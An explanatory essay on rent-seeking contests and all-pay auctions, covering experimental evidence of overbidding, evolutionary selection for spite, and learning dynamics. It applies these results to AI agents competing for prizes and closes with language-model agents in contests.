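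Known budget limits can prevent the duel. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, found that if two players have $2.50 each, the first should open with 60 cents and the second should stay silent. The argument works backwards from the $2.50 budget. A player that has already bid $1.55 can jump to $2.50 for another 95 cents, which is worth paying for a guaranteed dollar, so the other player won't challenge a bid of $1.55. A player that has bid 60 cents can likewise jump to $1.55 for another 95 cents. The second player therefore has no reason to challenge the opening bid of 60 cents, and the first player wins the dollar with a profit of 40 cents.

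With three players, one can fall behind and then leap back into the lead. Ødegaard and Zheng (2022), in *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction*, found equilibria in which the player in third place keeps trying to catch up until it is too far behind. Just before that point, the player in second place pauses so that the third can overtake the leader. Once a duel is possible, all three players expect to do better with the third still competing than if it dropped out. Innovation prizes with public rankings allow the same kind of comeback. In the $1 million Netflix Prize of 2006, for example, teams repeatedly submitted improved ways of predicting film ratings.

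### Leads that change hands

Many rivalries consist of a series of battles. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, ask when rivals in such a series spend nearly the whole prize. Suppose two agents fight a best-of-three series for $1 million and each battle is a lottery contest. Their model gives expected total spending of about $641,000, compared with $500,000 for a single battle. The first result keeps the total from being higher by discouraging further spending. After one battle, the leader's position is worth about $672,000, net of what it still expects to spend, and the trailing agent's is worth about $16,000. The trailing agent therefore spends little, so the leader doesn't need to spend much either.

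A longer series doesn't remove this effect. Deng and colleagues proved that spending in a best-of series stays below a fixed limit, which is less than the full prize, no matter how many battles the series contains. The same is true of a tug-of-war, in which an agent wins by getting a set number of battles ahead. In both formats an early victory counts as much as a late one, so a lucky start can become a secure lead.

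Rivals together spend nearly the full value of the prize only when leads are temporary, a condition that Deng and colleagues call transient dominance. Suppose that in 99 percent of contests each agent at some point falls so far behind that its prospects are worth at most 1 percent of the prize. At the start, an agent can expect to gain at most 1 percent of the prize from contests in which it falls that far behind, and at most another 1 percent from the rare contests in which it doesn't. Each agent's expected profit is therefore at most 2 percent of the prize, and the two agents' combined expected spending is at least 96 percent. Conversely, when expected spending is close to the full prize, both agents almost certainly fall far behind at some point.

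Repeated fights over incumbency meet this condition. A coin toss picks the first incumbent, and whoever is the incumbent after the last round wins the prize. In each round, a change in technology or tastes may reopen the competition. The incumbent then needs to win only one battle to keep its position, while the challenger must win several in a row to take over. Deng and colleagues compare this with markets in which a new technology removes an old advantage, as smartphones ended Nokia's lead in mobile phones.

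If every round reopens the competition, each battle is a lottery and a challenger needs two straight wins, the model gives these results:

| Rounds | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% |
| Unlimited | 91% |

If a challenger needs three straight wins, the rate eventually exceeds 99 percent, but only after about 160 rounds. This requirement makes any one lead safer, but an incumbent with almost the whole prize to lose spends heavily to protect its position, which it will probably lose anyway over enough rounds.

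### Paying for another try

Rivals can also spend as much in total as the prize is worth without choosing their spending at random. *Search Contests* models a contest in which the best random draw wins. Each contestant sets a standard in advance and submits the first draw that meets it. With two contestants, a $1 million prize and a cost of $1,000 per draw, only one draw in 500 meets the standard, so each contestant makes 500 draws and spends $500,000 on average.

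No profit is left because a draw that only just meets the standard is worth nothing to submit. It is bound to lose, since the rival will submit something better. The standard is the point at which submitting and drawing again are equally attractive, so drawing again is worth nothing too. As in the all-pay auction, total spending equals the full prize only on average. Luck determines how long each search lasts, and the two contestants together spend more than $1 million in about 41 percent of contests.

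Ten contestants also spend $1 million in total, but each settles for a lower standard and accepts one draw in a hundred.

If a deadline limits each of the two contestants to 500 draws, expected spending falls to about $550,000, even though each would average only 500 draws without the deadline. About a quarter of the time, a contestant runs out of draws before it meets its standard and has to submit its best draw so far. A mediocre draw can then win, so a contestant that already has one is less willing to pay for another.

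## What people do in contest experiments, and why they overspend

Economists can rarely observe what rivals spend in real contests, so they test the theory in laboratories. Chowdhury, Sheremeta and Turocy (2014), in *Overbidding and overspreading in rent-seeking experiments*, describe a typical session at the University of East Anglia. Twelve students played 30 lottery contests, and before each one a computer sorted them at random into anonymous groups of four. Each student could bid up to 80 experimental francs, and each franc bid counted as one ticket in a lottery for a prize of 80 francs. After the draw, the students saw their own bid, their group's total bid, whether they had won and what they had earned. At the end of the session, they received their earnings from five randomly chosen contests in pounds, plus a £15 fee to cover any losses.

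In equilibrium, each student would bid 15 francs, and together they would dissipate 75 percent of the prize. The students actually bid 26.2 francs on average, 75 percent more than the equilibrium bid, and dissipated 131 percent of the prize. Their bids fell during the first 15 contests but then stayed well above 15 francs. Bids also differed widely between students, although in equilibrium everyone would bid the same amount. In the second half of the experiment, 8 of the 36 students who played this version usually bid less than one franc.

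### Thirty studies of lottery contests

*Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reviewed 30 studies of lottery contests between equal rivals. In 28 of them, people bid significantly more than the Nash prediction, by 10 to 256 percent. The median overbidding rate was 72 percent across 39 observations, as some studies tested several versions of the contest.

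How much of the prize this dissipates depends on the number of contestants, n. The dissipation rate is

(1 + overbidding rate) × (n − 1)/n

For example, an overbidding rate of 72 percent gives a dissipation rate of 86 percent with two contestants and 129 percent with four. With n contestants, over-dissipation begins when the overbidding rate exceeds 1/(n − 1), which is 100 percent for two contestants, 33 percent for four and 11 percent for ten. In Sheremeta's data, average total spending exceeded the prize in only 3 of the 18 observations with two contestants, but in 17 of the 21 with three or more.

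An experiment by Lim, Matros and Turocy, included in the review, shows why larger groups do worse. The prize was 1,000 points, and each contestant could bid up to 1,200.

| Contestants | Predicted bid | Average bid | Overbidding rate | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 30% | 65% |
| 4 | 187.5 | 302 | 61% | 121% |
| 9 | 98.8 | 326 | 230% | 293% |

Participants bid about the same amount whether they had one rival or eight, so groups of nine spent almost three times what the prize was worth. In equilibrium, contestants bid less as the group grows, which keeps their total spending below the value of the prize.

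In the regressions that Chowdhury and Marini report for the whole data set, each additional contestant raises the overbidding rate by about 20 percentage points. The rate rises with the endowment, the money that contestants can bid, until the endowment is about 1.4 times the prize, and then falls. In their own analysis, Chowdhury and Marini also find that the rate is about 45 percentage points higher when people play only once than when they play repeatedly against changing opponents, a difference they attribute to inexperience.

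They also warn that their method falls short of good practice for combining studies, because they had no standard errors or sample sizes and so gave every average the same weight. They found less overbidding in countries with more ethnic, linguistic and religious diversity, but advise against reading much into this because the experiments took place in only five countries, all Western. There are also only three observations from groups of more than four, and five of the seven one-shot observations come from a single study.

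### All-pay auctions in the laboratory

Pairs of people bid much closer to what theory predicts in an all-pay auction than in a lottery. In *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking* (Potters, de Vries and van Winden, 1998), students in Amsterdam competed for a prize of 13 points. Each student had 15 points to bid, met a new opponent in each of 30 rounds, and had a printed table of the expected earnings from every combination of bids. Some students played only lottery contests and the others only all-pay auctions.

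| | Lottery: predicted | Lottery: observed | All-pay: predicted | All-pay: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average bid | 3 | 5.05 | 6 | 5.96 |
| Contests in which total bids exceeded the prize | 0% | 21% | 39% | 38% |

These students overbid by 68 percent in the lottery, even with the table in front of them, and hardly at all in the all-pay auction. In the last ten rounds, the average lottery bid was down to 4.50, still 50 percent too high.

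The all-pay result doesn't extend to larger groups. Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, found that people spent more in all-pay auctions than in lotteries, as theory predicts, but exceeded the predicted amount in both. Their groups of four dissipated 110 percent of the prize in the lotteries, where theory predicts 75 percent. Gneezy and Smorodinsky found persistent overbidding in all-pay auctions at every group size they tested, from four to twelve bidders.

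Potters and colleagues object that Davis and Reilly's bidders had limited cash, and that an all-pay auction with four bidders has many equilibria and so gives no clear prediction for individual behaviour. It does give a clear prediction for total spending, because in every equilibrium equal rivals together spend the value of the prize on average. Limited cash cannot raise that total.

Even when the average bid matches the theory, individual bids don't. In theory, each of two bidders is equally likely to bid any amount between zero and the value of the prize. In practice, bids cluster near the top and bottom of that range, as Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee note in their survey. For example, students at the University of St. Gallen bid in all-pay auctions for 100 points. They averaged 42 points in pairs and 37 in groups of three, neither significantly different from the predicted 50 and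 33. But very low bids and bids close to 100 were far more common than those in between. People may prefer gambling to accepting a loss, which would make a middling bid the worst choice because it uses up many points and still often loses.

A competent optimizer would exploit such clustering. If its rival bids almost nothing half the time and almost 100 the other half, a bid of 10 wins half the auctions, for an average profit of 40. If all the rivals reasoned this way, they would soon place bids in the middle of the range too.

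### Mistakes

The most common explanation for overbidding is that people make mistakes. Economists model these with a quantal response equilibrium, in which contestants are more likely to choose better bids but don't always choose the best one. In the usual version, the probability of bidding x is proportional to

exp(expected profit from x / μ)

where μ measures how noisy the choices are. Everyone's expected profit takes account of the noise in everyone else's bids. If μ is close to zero, contestants almost always choose the best bid, and the result is the Nash equilibrium. If μ is very large, they are equally likely to choose any bid they can afford.

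In most experiments, contestants have more room to bid above the equilibrium than below it, so random mistakes tend to raise average spending rather than cancel out. With four contestants and a prize of 120, the equilibrium bid is 22.5, but someone who picks at random from zero to 120 bids 60 on average.

Sheremeta tested this in an earlier experiment by varying the maximum bid. Four contestants competed for a prize of 120, and they could bid up to 60 in some groups and up to 40 in others. Neither limit should affect the equilibrium bid. Purely random choices would average 30 in the first case and 20 in the second, and the actual averages were 29.3 and 21.0. The lower limit turned overbidding into slight underbidding. As Sheremeta acknowledges, the groups with the higher limit also had more money, which may itself have made them more willing to spend.

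Sheremeta uses the same idea to explain the two studies in his review without significant overbidding, since both limited bids to well below the value of the prize. The explanation fits one study, where the limit was 20 and the equilibrium was 13.5. People bid 9.4, close to the average of 10 that random bids would produce. In the other study, the limit was 24 and random bids would average 12, but people bid 8.11, almost exactly the equilibrium of 8. They had a table of expected payoffs and faced the same opponent every time, so they may have understood the game better or learned to hold back.

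Large mistakes also reduce expected profit by only a small amount. If three rivals each bid 22.5 for a prize of 120, a fourth contestant that also bids 22.5 has an expected profit of 7.5. If it doubles its bid, its expected profit falls to 3. That difference of 4.5 is hard to notice when each contest ends in either a gain of about 100 or the loss of the whole bid.

People make fewer mistakes when they decide in pairs. When Sheremeta and Zhang had pairs discuss and choose each bid together, the pairs bid 25 percent less than individuals did.

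An optimizer that can calculate its expected profit and pursues small gains as carefully as large ones would not make these mistakes. But a system that chooses almost at random between options with similar payoffs, or that is still trying things out, would overspend as people do. Its errors would cost more if it had a larger budget.

### The pleasure of winning

Perhaps people bid more because they enjoy winning. To test this, Sheremeta had groups of four play 30 contests for a prize of 120 and then bid once more for a prize of zero. They knew the prize was worth nothing and that they would have to pay their bids, but more than 40 percent still bid something. People who bid more for the worthless prize had also tended to bid more for the real one, although the correlation was modest, at 0.31.

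The test isn't conclusive. Some people may have bid because they thought the experimenter wanted them to, and people who were confused about the earlier contests may have been confused about this one too.

If each contestant values winning itself at w, on top of the prize V, the equilibrium bid is the one for a prize of V + w. For the pleasure of winning alone to produce an overbidding rate of 72 percent, w would have to be 72 percent of V. That is conceivable in a laboratory, where prizes are often worth only a few dollars. In the million-dollar bounty, each owner would have to value the pleasure of winning at $720,000. Nobody knows how this pleasure changes with the size of the prize or the number of rivals.

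In *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2019), people in groups of six each chose, in each of 40 rounds, whether to enter a lottery contest for 120 points or take a sure payment. The payment was 6 points in some sessions and 48 in others. In half the sessions, entrants learned before bidding how many others had entered.

| Sure payment | Entrants know the number of rivals | Share who entered (predicted) | Average bid of entrants (predicted) |
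|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yes | 57% (77%) | 35 (20) |
| 6 | No | 48% (77%) | 45 (20) |
| 48 | Yes | 37% (23%) | 46 (21) |
| 48 | No | 36% (23%) | 29 (21) |

The figures are for rounds 26 to 40, when people had plenty of experience, but entrants still bid too much in all four versions. Too few people entered when the alternative was poor, and too many when it was good. For the sessions where people knew the number of entrants, Boosey and colleagues explain the results by a combination of the pleasure of winning and regret. Someone who has turned down 48 points to enter would regret it if they lost, so they bid more to avoid losing.

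An optimizer would value winning for its own sake only if its objective rewards winning. An owner could create such an objective by accident, for instance by training an agent to win as many contests as possible without penalizing it for the computing it uses. If winning also brings publicity or new customers, those benefits are part of the prize, and spending more to get them is not a mistake.

### Beating the others

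Some people care how much they earn compared with their rivals. They have an extra reason to bid, because a higher bid reduces their rivals' chances of winning as well as improving their own.

Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter measured such preferences separately, by having people make a series of choices between two options, and then had the same people compete at a real task. Those whose choices had shown spite or a dislike of inequality worked significantly harder to win. Mago, Savikhin and Sheremeta fitted a model with both motives to people's bids in a lottery contest, and classified 67 percent of them as trying to earn more than the others and 51 percent as enjoying winning. They also found that people bid less when they could see photographs of their opponents, perhaps because beating someone is less pleasant when you have seen their face.

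Whether an optimizer would share this motive depends on how its owner measures success. An agent that maximizes its own profit has no reason to care what its rivals earn, but it does have one if its owner keeps it only when it outperforms them. Evolutionary game theory predicts how much agents selected this way spend.

### Other people's money

In most experiments, contestants bid with money the experimenter has just given them, and people may spend a gift more freely than their own earnings. Price and Sheremeta tested this in two experiments. People bid less when they had to earn the money first. They also bid less when they received the money a little at a time instead of all at once.

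In theory, neither change should matter as long as people can afford the equilibrium bid. Mistakes can explain why bids rise with endowments, up to a point. Chowdhury and Marini attribute the decline in bids at very large endowments to wealth, since a prize means less to someone who already has plenty of money.

An optimizer has no reason to treat a dollar differently because it was a gift, provided that it could keep the dollar or spend it on something else. But if a company gives its agent computing time that expires at the end of the month, unspent time is worth nothing to the agent. The agent might as well use all of it on the contest, even though the company pays for the electricity.

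### Learning from luck

A lottery contest is hard to learn by playing. If four contestants all bid the equilibrium amount, each loses three times out of four, and the result of any one contest shows almost nothing about whether a bid was wise. People may even learn the wrong lesson. In several experiments, those who had just won tended to bid more in the next contest, although the draws were independent.

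In *Information feedback and contest structure in rent-seeking games*, Fallucchi, Renner and Sefton (2013) gave people more time to learn, with 60 contests in a row. Some groups saw only their own choices and earnings, while others also saw their rivals'. In a lottery contest, groups of three without information about rivals spent a combined 111 percent of the prize on average. Information about rivals reduced this overbidding in the long run. But when contestants shared the prize in proportion to their bids, with no luck involved, the same information led them to spend more in later contests.

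Sharing the prize makes learning easier because every change in effort has a visible effect on earnings. The East Anglia experiment compared sharing with a lottery and also varied the cost of effort. In half the sessions, each unit of effort cost one franc. In the other half, e units cost e²/30 francs, so each unit cost more than the one before. The predicted effort was 15 units in all four versions.

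| Prize | Cost of effort | Average effort | Average spending each | Dissipation rate | Predicted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Constant | 26.2 | 26.2 | 131% | 75% |
| Shared | Constant | 23.0 | 23.0 | 115% | 75% |
| Lottery | Rising | 29.0 | 39.4 | 197% | 38% |
| Shared | Rising | 17.7 | 12.9 | 65% | 38% |

Sharing the prize removed most of the overbidding with rising costs, but with constant costs it reduced effort only slightly, and that difference could be due to chance. Bids also varied less between people, and from one contest to the next, when the prize was shared.

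Spending should fall when each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and it did when contestants shared the prize. When they competed for it by lottery, average effort was slightly but not significantly higher than with constant unit costs, and groups spent almost twice what the prize was worth. Rising unit costs had made small bids cheaper and very large ones prohibitively expensive, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that the cheaper small bids drew in people who would otherwise have stayed out. Most students in the lottery with rising costs chose an effort between 20 and 30 units. Random mistakes cannot explain that, because in a quantal response equilibrium, which allows for such mistakes, the most common effort would be below 15.

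In a rank-order tournament, the best performance wins, but luck affects how well each contestant performs. People in tournament experiments usually put in about the predicted effort. The same researchers suggest that rising costs, which these experiments usually have, may explain this puzzling result. But their own lottery results count against this explanation, because a tournament, like a lottery, has a single winner and an element of luck.

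The experiment can't show why sharing helped, because sharing simultaneously makes learning easier, removes most of the risk, and leaves no clear winner to enjoy the victory.

An optimizer would also learn slowly if its only evidence were its own wins and losses in a few dozen contests. But if it knows the rule that decides the winner, it can calculate the expected profit from each bid or simulate thousands of contests before it spends anything. It then needs experience only to learn how its rivals behave.

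### Misjudging the odds

People might also overbid because they are wrong about their chances. For a contestant that maximizes expected profit in a lottery contest, there is a simple limit to how much this can explain. Suppose it believes that it has a chance q of winning with the bid it has chosen. Another dollar is then worth spending until the bid equals

V × q × (1 − q)

This is never more than a quarter of the prize, which is what the contestant bids if it believes its chance of winning is one in two. The limit holds even if the contestant misjudges its rivals' bids or its own ability, as long as it doesn't overestimate the value of the prize. In 37 of the 39 observations in Sheremeta's review, people bid more than a quarter of the prize on average.

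With two contestants, wrong beliefs about a rival can only lower a bid, because the equilibrium bid, a quarter of the prize, is already the most that any belief could justify. Sheremeta makes this point, but it doesn't extend to larger groups. With four contestants, someone who underestimates the others' bids might bid up to 33 percent more than the equilibrium amount. Still, there is little sign that wrong beliefs are the main cause of overbidding. When Boosey and colleagues asked people to guess their rivals' average bid, the guesses were fairly accurate. Fonseca found that people overbid even when they could see their opponent's bid before choosing their own.

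People also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are, and large ones as smaller. Baharad and Nitzan calculated that in a lottery contest with 15 contestants, this bias would raise each bid from 6 to 7 percent of the prize. With two contestants, it would lower each bid from 25 to 13 percent, so it cannot explain why pairs overbid. Aversion to risk or losses doesn't explain overbidding either, since people who are more averse to either bid less.

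Overconfidence has a similar pattern. In the model by Santos-Pinto and Sekeris, each contestant believes that its own effort counts for λ times as much as it really does. If all n contestants have the same bias, each believes its chance of winning is λ/(λ + n − 1), and bids

λ(n − 1)V / (λ + n − 1)²

Suppose the owners of the ten agents competing for the $1 million bounty all believe that their agent's computing is 50 percent more effective than it is. Each owner expects a one in seven chance of winning, and so spends about $122,000 instead of $90,000 and expects a profit of about $20,000. The real chance is one in ten, so each owner loses about $22,000 on average. Together they spend 122 percent of the prize. With only two owners, the same bias would reduce spending from $250,000 each to $240,000, because each would think they were already ahead.

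Overconfidence alone cannot cause over-dissipation with four or fewer contestants, however large the bias, because none of them spends more than a quarter of the prize. It also cannot explain why pairs overbid. It might matter in larger groups, but Sheremeta found no experiment that had examined it systematically, and Santos-Pinto and Sekeris leave testing their model to future research.

An optimizer could calculate perfectly and still be overconfident. It might have been trained on easier problems, or its owner might have tested it against weaker rivals than it now faces. Ten copies of the same model could all share the error, each estimating that it is slightly better than the other nine.

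## What selection and learning algorithms converge to

An agent can settle on how much to spend without calculating an equilibrium. Its developer may try many versions and keep the ones that do best, or the agent may adjust its spending after each contest based on what it earned. The resulting amount can vary greatly depending on whether the process rewards an agent's profit or its lead over its rivals.

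### Selection by relative success

Suppose two agents compete for the $1 million bounty in a long series of lottery contests, after which the developer discards the agent with the lower average profit and copies the other. In the Nash equilibrium, each spends $250,000 and expects a profit of $250,000. If one doubles its spending to $500,000, its expected profit falls to about $167,000, but its rival's falls to about $83,000. The bigger spender therefore survives, even though it earns less than it would have in equilibrium. Biologists call this spite, the willingness to accept a loss to impose a larger one on someone else.

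Once both agents spend $500,000, they break even, and neither can earn more than the other by changing its spending. An agent that went back to $250,000 would make $83,000, but its rival would make $167,000, so the developer would discard the agent that spent less.

An outlay of $500,000 is then an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, a rare alternative cannot outperform it. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the concept in 1973 for very large populations, where one unusual individual hardly affects the others and every stable strategy is also a Nash equilibrium. In a small population, one agent's extra spending noticeably lowers what the others earn, and evolution need not lead to a Nash equilibrium, as *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) also notes.

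To find the stable outlay when all n members of a population compete in the same contest, suppose that one agent spends x and each of the others spends y. The first agent's lead over the average rival is

V(xʳ − yʳ) / (xʳ + (n − 1)yʳ) − (x − y)

If y is stable, this lead is never above zero, and it reaches zero when x = y. Setting its derivative with respect to x to zero at that point gives rV/(ny) = 1, and so

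y = rV/n

Together the agents spend rV, however many there are, so they spend more than the prize when r is above 1. *Evolutionary Rent-Seeking* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2001) calls this result an "overdissipation law". The formula holds up to r = n/(n − 1), the same limit as for the symmetric Nash equilibrium. The table compares average total outlay for the $1 million bounty under the two objectives.

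| Contest | Agents | Each maximizes its profit | Each maximizes its lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (r = 1) | 2 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Lottery (r = 1) | 10 | $900,000 | $1,000,000 |
| r = 1.5 | 2 | $750,000 | $1,500,000 |
| All-pay auction | 2 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| All-pay auction | 10 | $1,000,000 | $1,111,000 |

With two agents and r = 1.5, each loses $250,000 on average. An agent that dropped out would lose nothing, but it would fall behind the other agent, which would then win for certain and make $250,000. In the all-pay auction, each agent is equally likely to spend any amount up to $2 million. Half the time, an agent spends more than the prize is worth, which a profit-maximizing agent never does.

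Selection by relative success also makes agents more willing to enter. Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018), in *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, found that when entry is costly, the combined cost of entry and effort can exceed the prize even if r is below 1. Suppose two agents compete in a lottery contest for a $1 million prize, and entry costs each of them $250,000. Profit-maximizing agents enter, spend another $250,000 each on effort and break even on average. Agents that maximize their lead over their rival spend another $500,000 each on effort, which brings the total for both to $1.5 million.

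### Whose profits the selection compares

In all these cases, the stable outlay is n/(n − 1) times the Nash outlay. Spite therefore doubles the outlay with two agents but raises it by only 11 percent with ten and 1 percent with a hundred.

Here n is the number of agents whose profits the developer compares, which may be larger than the number in any one contest. Gu and colleagues proved that the factor is still n/(n − 1) when each of n potential contestants takes part with a fixed probability. The same reasoning applies if a developer keeps a pool of 100 agents, draws two at random for each contest and ranks the whole pool by average profit. The stable outlay is then about $252,500. An agent that spends more reduces the profit of only the rival it meets, but it has to outperform all 99 others.

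A large pool does not give this protection if the developer compares each agent only with the rival it has just faced. John Morgan and Ken Steiglitz modelled this local selection in 2003. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024) describes their measure of spite, β, under which an agent maximizes its own payoff minus β times its rival's. In a contest between two agents, each then spends (1 + β)rV/4. With r = 1, that is $250,000 if β = 0, $375,000 if β = 0.5 and $500,000 if β = 1.

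These figures assume that the developer averages profits over many contests. Selecting agents after a single contest pushes spending higher still, because the bigger spender is more likely to win, and the winner ends up with more money than the loser unless it outspent the loser by more than the prize. Each round of selection therefore favours higher spending, and spending rises until the agents' budgets limit it.

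### Is it really over-dissipation?

Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, argues that economists have compared spending in these contests with the wrong prize value. In nature, no outside sponsor supplies the prize, so the winner's gain comes from the losers. If the winner gains V and the n − 1 losers share that loss equally, the difference between winning and losing is nV/(n − 1), or twice the prize when there are two contestants. Leininger calls this difference the transfer value. He shows that contestants selected for relative success spend exactly as much as profit-maximizing contestants would if the prize came from the losers, and that their expected total spending never exceeds the transfer value.

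For the bounty, this changes only the label. The software company pays the $1 million, and owners who together spend $1.5 million to win it end up $500,000 poorer as a group. But sometimes the losers do pay for the prize. Suppose two online shops each earn $1 million a year from their customers, and the winner of an advertising contest takes all the customers of both. A shop that spends nothing loses its customers to the other. Each shop stands to gain or lose $1 million, so in a lottery contest each spends $500,000 even if it cares only about its own profit.

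The process that is supposed to produce over-dissipation requires contestants to keep imitating behaviour that loses money, which Sano (2009) considers implausible in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*. Under an imitation rule he finds more realistic, contestants may still end up spending the full value of the prize when r is above 1.

The objection is persuasive when the contestants are people, who can see that everyone is losing money and stop. An automated selection procedure stops only if its designer makes it compare profits with zero. If it only ranks the agents against one another, an agent that stays out and loses nothing can still rank last.

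### Which AI agents resemble this

Tournament selection is the closest match. A developer runs many variants of an agent against one another, copies the most successful and discards the rest. If success is measured by profit and the pool is large, the result is close to the Nash equilibrium. If the pool is small or the developer compares agents in pairs, the agents learn to spend spitefully. If success is measured by the share of contests won, with no charge for computing, they learn to spend everything they have.

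Rewarding rank has the same effect within a single agent's training. An agent rewarded for finishing with more money than its rivals gains as much from a dollar they lose as from a dollar it makes.

Competition among the companies that own the agents may also select for relative success. Gu and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1950 described the economy as a system that adopts behaviour according to its relative success or profit. Competition most resembles this kind of selection when a few companies compete for the same investors, who back whichever is ahead. It resembles it less when each company must cover its own costs, because a company that loses money every year eventually closes even if its rivals lose more.

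Training an agent on its own profit does not reward spite. But spite can return if the developer trains several agents this way and then deploys only the one that beats the others.

### Learning from one's own profit

The simplest learner observes what its rivals spend and switches to the best reply. Ghosh proved that identical contestants who take turns doing this approach the Nash equilibrium, but that contestants with different costs may cycle forever. In a lottery contest between two agents, this cycling can happen when one pays more than about 5.8 times as much as the other for the same computing.

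Suppose that one agent pays $1 a unit and the other pays $9. In equilibrium, each spends $90,000. If the cheaper agent starts by spending only $100, the best replies then run as follows:

| Move | Agent with cheap computing | Agent with dear computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | |
| 2 | | $29,100 |
| 3 | $53,600 | |
| 4 | | $212,000 |
| 5 | $130,000 | |
| 6 | | $0 |

With no active rival, the cheaper agent can again win with $100, and the cycle repeats. The agents never settle, but their spending doesn't keep escalating and peaks at a combined $342,000.

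Smaller adjustments solve the problem. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024), in *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs*, studied contestants who move gradually towards their best replies, as a Bitcoin miner might by buying equipment a little at a time. They proved that such contestants always converge to the equilibrium, even with different costs, provided that r is at most 1 and each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before. The sum of what each contestant could gain by switching to its best reply shrinks rapidly towards zero. Contestants who respond to their rivals' average past effort also converge to the equilibrium.

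Many AI systems learn by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing their behaviour in small steps that increase their reward. In a lottery contest, gradient learners that take small enough steps converge to the equilibrium because the game is strictly monotone, which roughly means that when outlays move away from the equilibrium, the combined incentives push them back. According to *On Stability and Learning of Competitive Equilibrium in Generalized Fisher Market Models* (2025), contests in which agents spend several resources at once are also strictly monotone if the prices of those resources are fixed.

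The guarantee weakens as the contest becomes more decisive. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) examines two gradient learners with r = 2, where each spends $500,000 in equilibrium to compete for a $1 million prize. The learners return to the equilibrium if they start near it, for example if both start between $270,000 and $730,000, but there is no proof that they reach it from every starting point. An agent that spends $50,000 against a rival's $500,000 gains only 39 cents in expected winnings from spending another dollar, so it cuts its spending further.

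### Learning without regret

An agent's regret is the extra profit it would have made by spending the same amount in every contest, using whichever amount was best in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's average regret shrinks towards zero as it plays more contests, whatever its rivals do. In many games, two such algorithms could reach a wide range of outcomes, including some that resemble collusion.

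In a contest they have much less freedom. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg, 2026) proves that in two-player Tullock contests with r below 2, the only outcome compatible with no regret is the Nash equilibrium. For example, if two agents in a lottery contest each spend $50,000, each expects a profit of $450,000. Either could have expected about $583,000 by spending $250,000 instead, so both have regret. If they each spend $500,000, they expect to break even, and either could have expected about $83,000 by spending $250,000 instead.

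At any other combination of spending, the amounts each agent would have gained by switching alone to $250,000 also add up to more than zero. Their average regret can therefore disappear only if both settle at $250,000. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg note that earlier work by Even-Dar, Mansour and Nadav on a wider class of games implies the same for Tullock contests.

The result rules out both a tacit understanding to spend little and lasting escalation between no-regret learners. It doesn't apply to agents that remember what their rivals did and punish them for it. Two such agents could both spend a token amount, each ready to spend heavily if the other did.

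A weaker guarantee holds for every contest, regardless of how decisive it is or how many agents take part. Staying out costs nothing, so agents with no regret cannot lose money on average in the long run, and their total outlay therefore cannot average more than the value of the prize.

### All-pay auctions and endless cycles

Learners have more trouble with all-pay auctions, where best replies cycle and bidders randomize in every equilibrium. In *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) simulated both kinds of contest with no-regret learners that assign a probability to every possible bid and raise the probabilities of bids that would have done well. They counted a run as converged if, within 2,000 rounds, neither agent could gain more than a negligible amount by changing its strategy. Pairs of learners converged in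 lottery contests, but not in all-pay auctions where each bidder knew what the prize was worth to the other.

The researchers trace the difference to a property they call potentialness. It measures, from 0 to 1, how close a game is to one where any agent that improves its own payoff also raises a single score common to all agents. Agents in a game with such a score can keep improving only until the score reaches a peak. In randomly generated games, learners rarely converged when potentialness was below 0.4 and usually converged when it was above 0.6. Potentialness is very low for the all-pay auction and much higher for the lottery contest.

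Although spending never settles in the all-pay auction, its long-run average is predictable for two equal agents. If each agent also received a payment equal to its rival's outlay, their incentives would stay the same, because neither could influence the payment it received. But their combined profit would always be $1 million, so any gain for one would be a loss for the other. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (2017) shows that a broad family of no-regret learners cycle in games of this type, even if the agents use different versions of the algorithm. But no-regret learners' bids, averaged over time, approach the equilibrium bids. The two agents' total outlay therefore averages the full $1 million in the long run, as it would if they chose their bids at random according to the equilibrium.

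If each agent knows only its own valuation of the prize, it no longer needs to randomize, because its rival cannot predict its bid. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues report that gradient-based algorithms can learn the equilibrium of this version. This version is also less wasteful. If each of two agents is equally likely to value the prize at any amount up to $1 million, together they spend $333,000 on average, half the prize's average value to the winner.

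Ordinary auctions, in which only the winner pays, can also be easy to learn. In *Convergence Analysis of No-Regret Bidding Algorithms in Repeated Auctions*, Feng, Guruganesh and colleagues (2020) proved that when the winner pays the second-highest bid, common no-regret algorithms learn to bid their true valuations with high probability after an initial period of random bidding.

That initial period costs much more in a contest, where every bidder pays. If ten agents start by choosing random outlays between zero and $1 million, they spend a total of $5 million on average for their first $1 million prize. An agent that practises in simulation avoids most of this loss. One that has to learn from real contests may enter only a few, so the guarantees about its long-run average are little help in predicting what it will spend.

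## Language-model agents in contests

A learning algorithm has to infer how a contest works from its own profits and losses, but a language model can use written rules. Its training data include textbooks and research papers, which may already describe the equilibrium. For this reason, Teo (2026) predicts in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models will play well-known games close to the theoretical solution, without the errors typical of people. Teo reviewed 15 studies and found that models mostly behave more fairly, more cooperatively or closer to equilibrium than people do. None of the studies compared models with people in Tullock contests or all-pay auctions.

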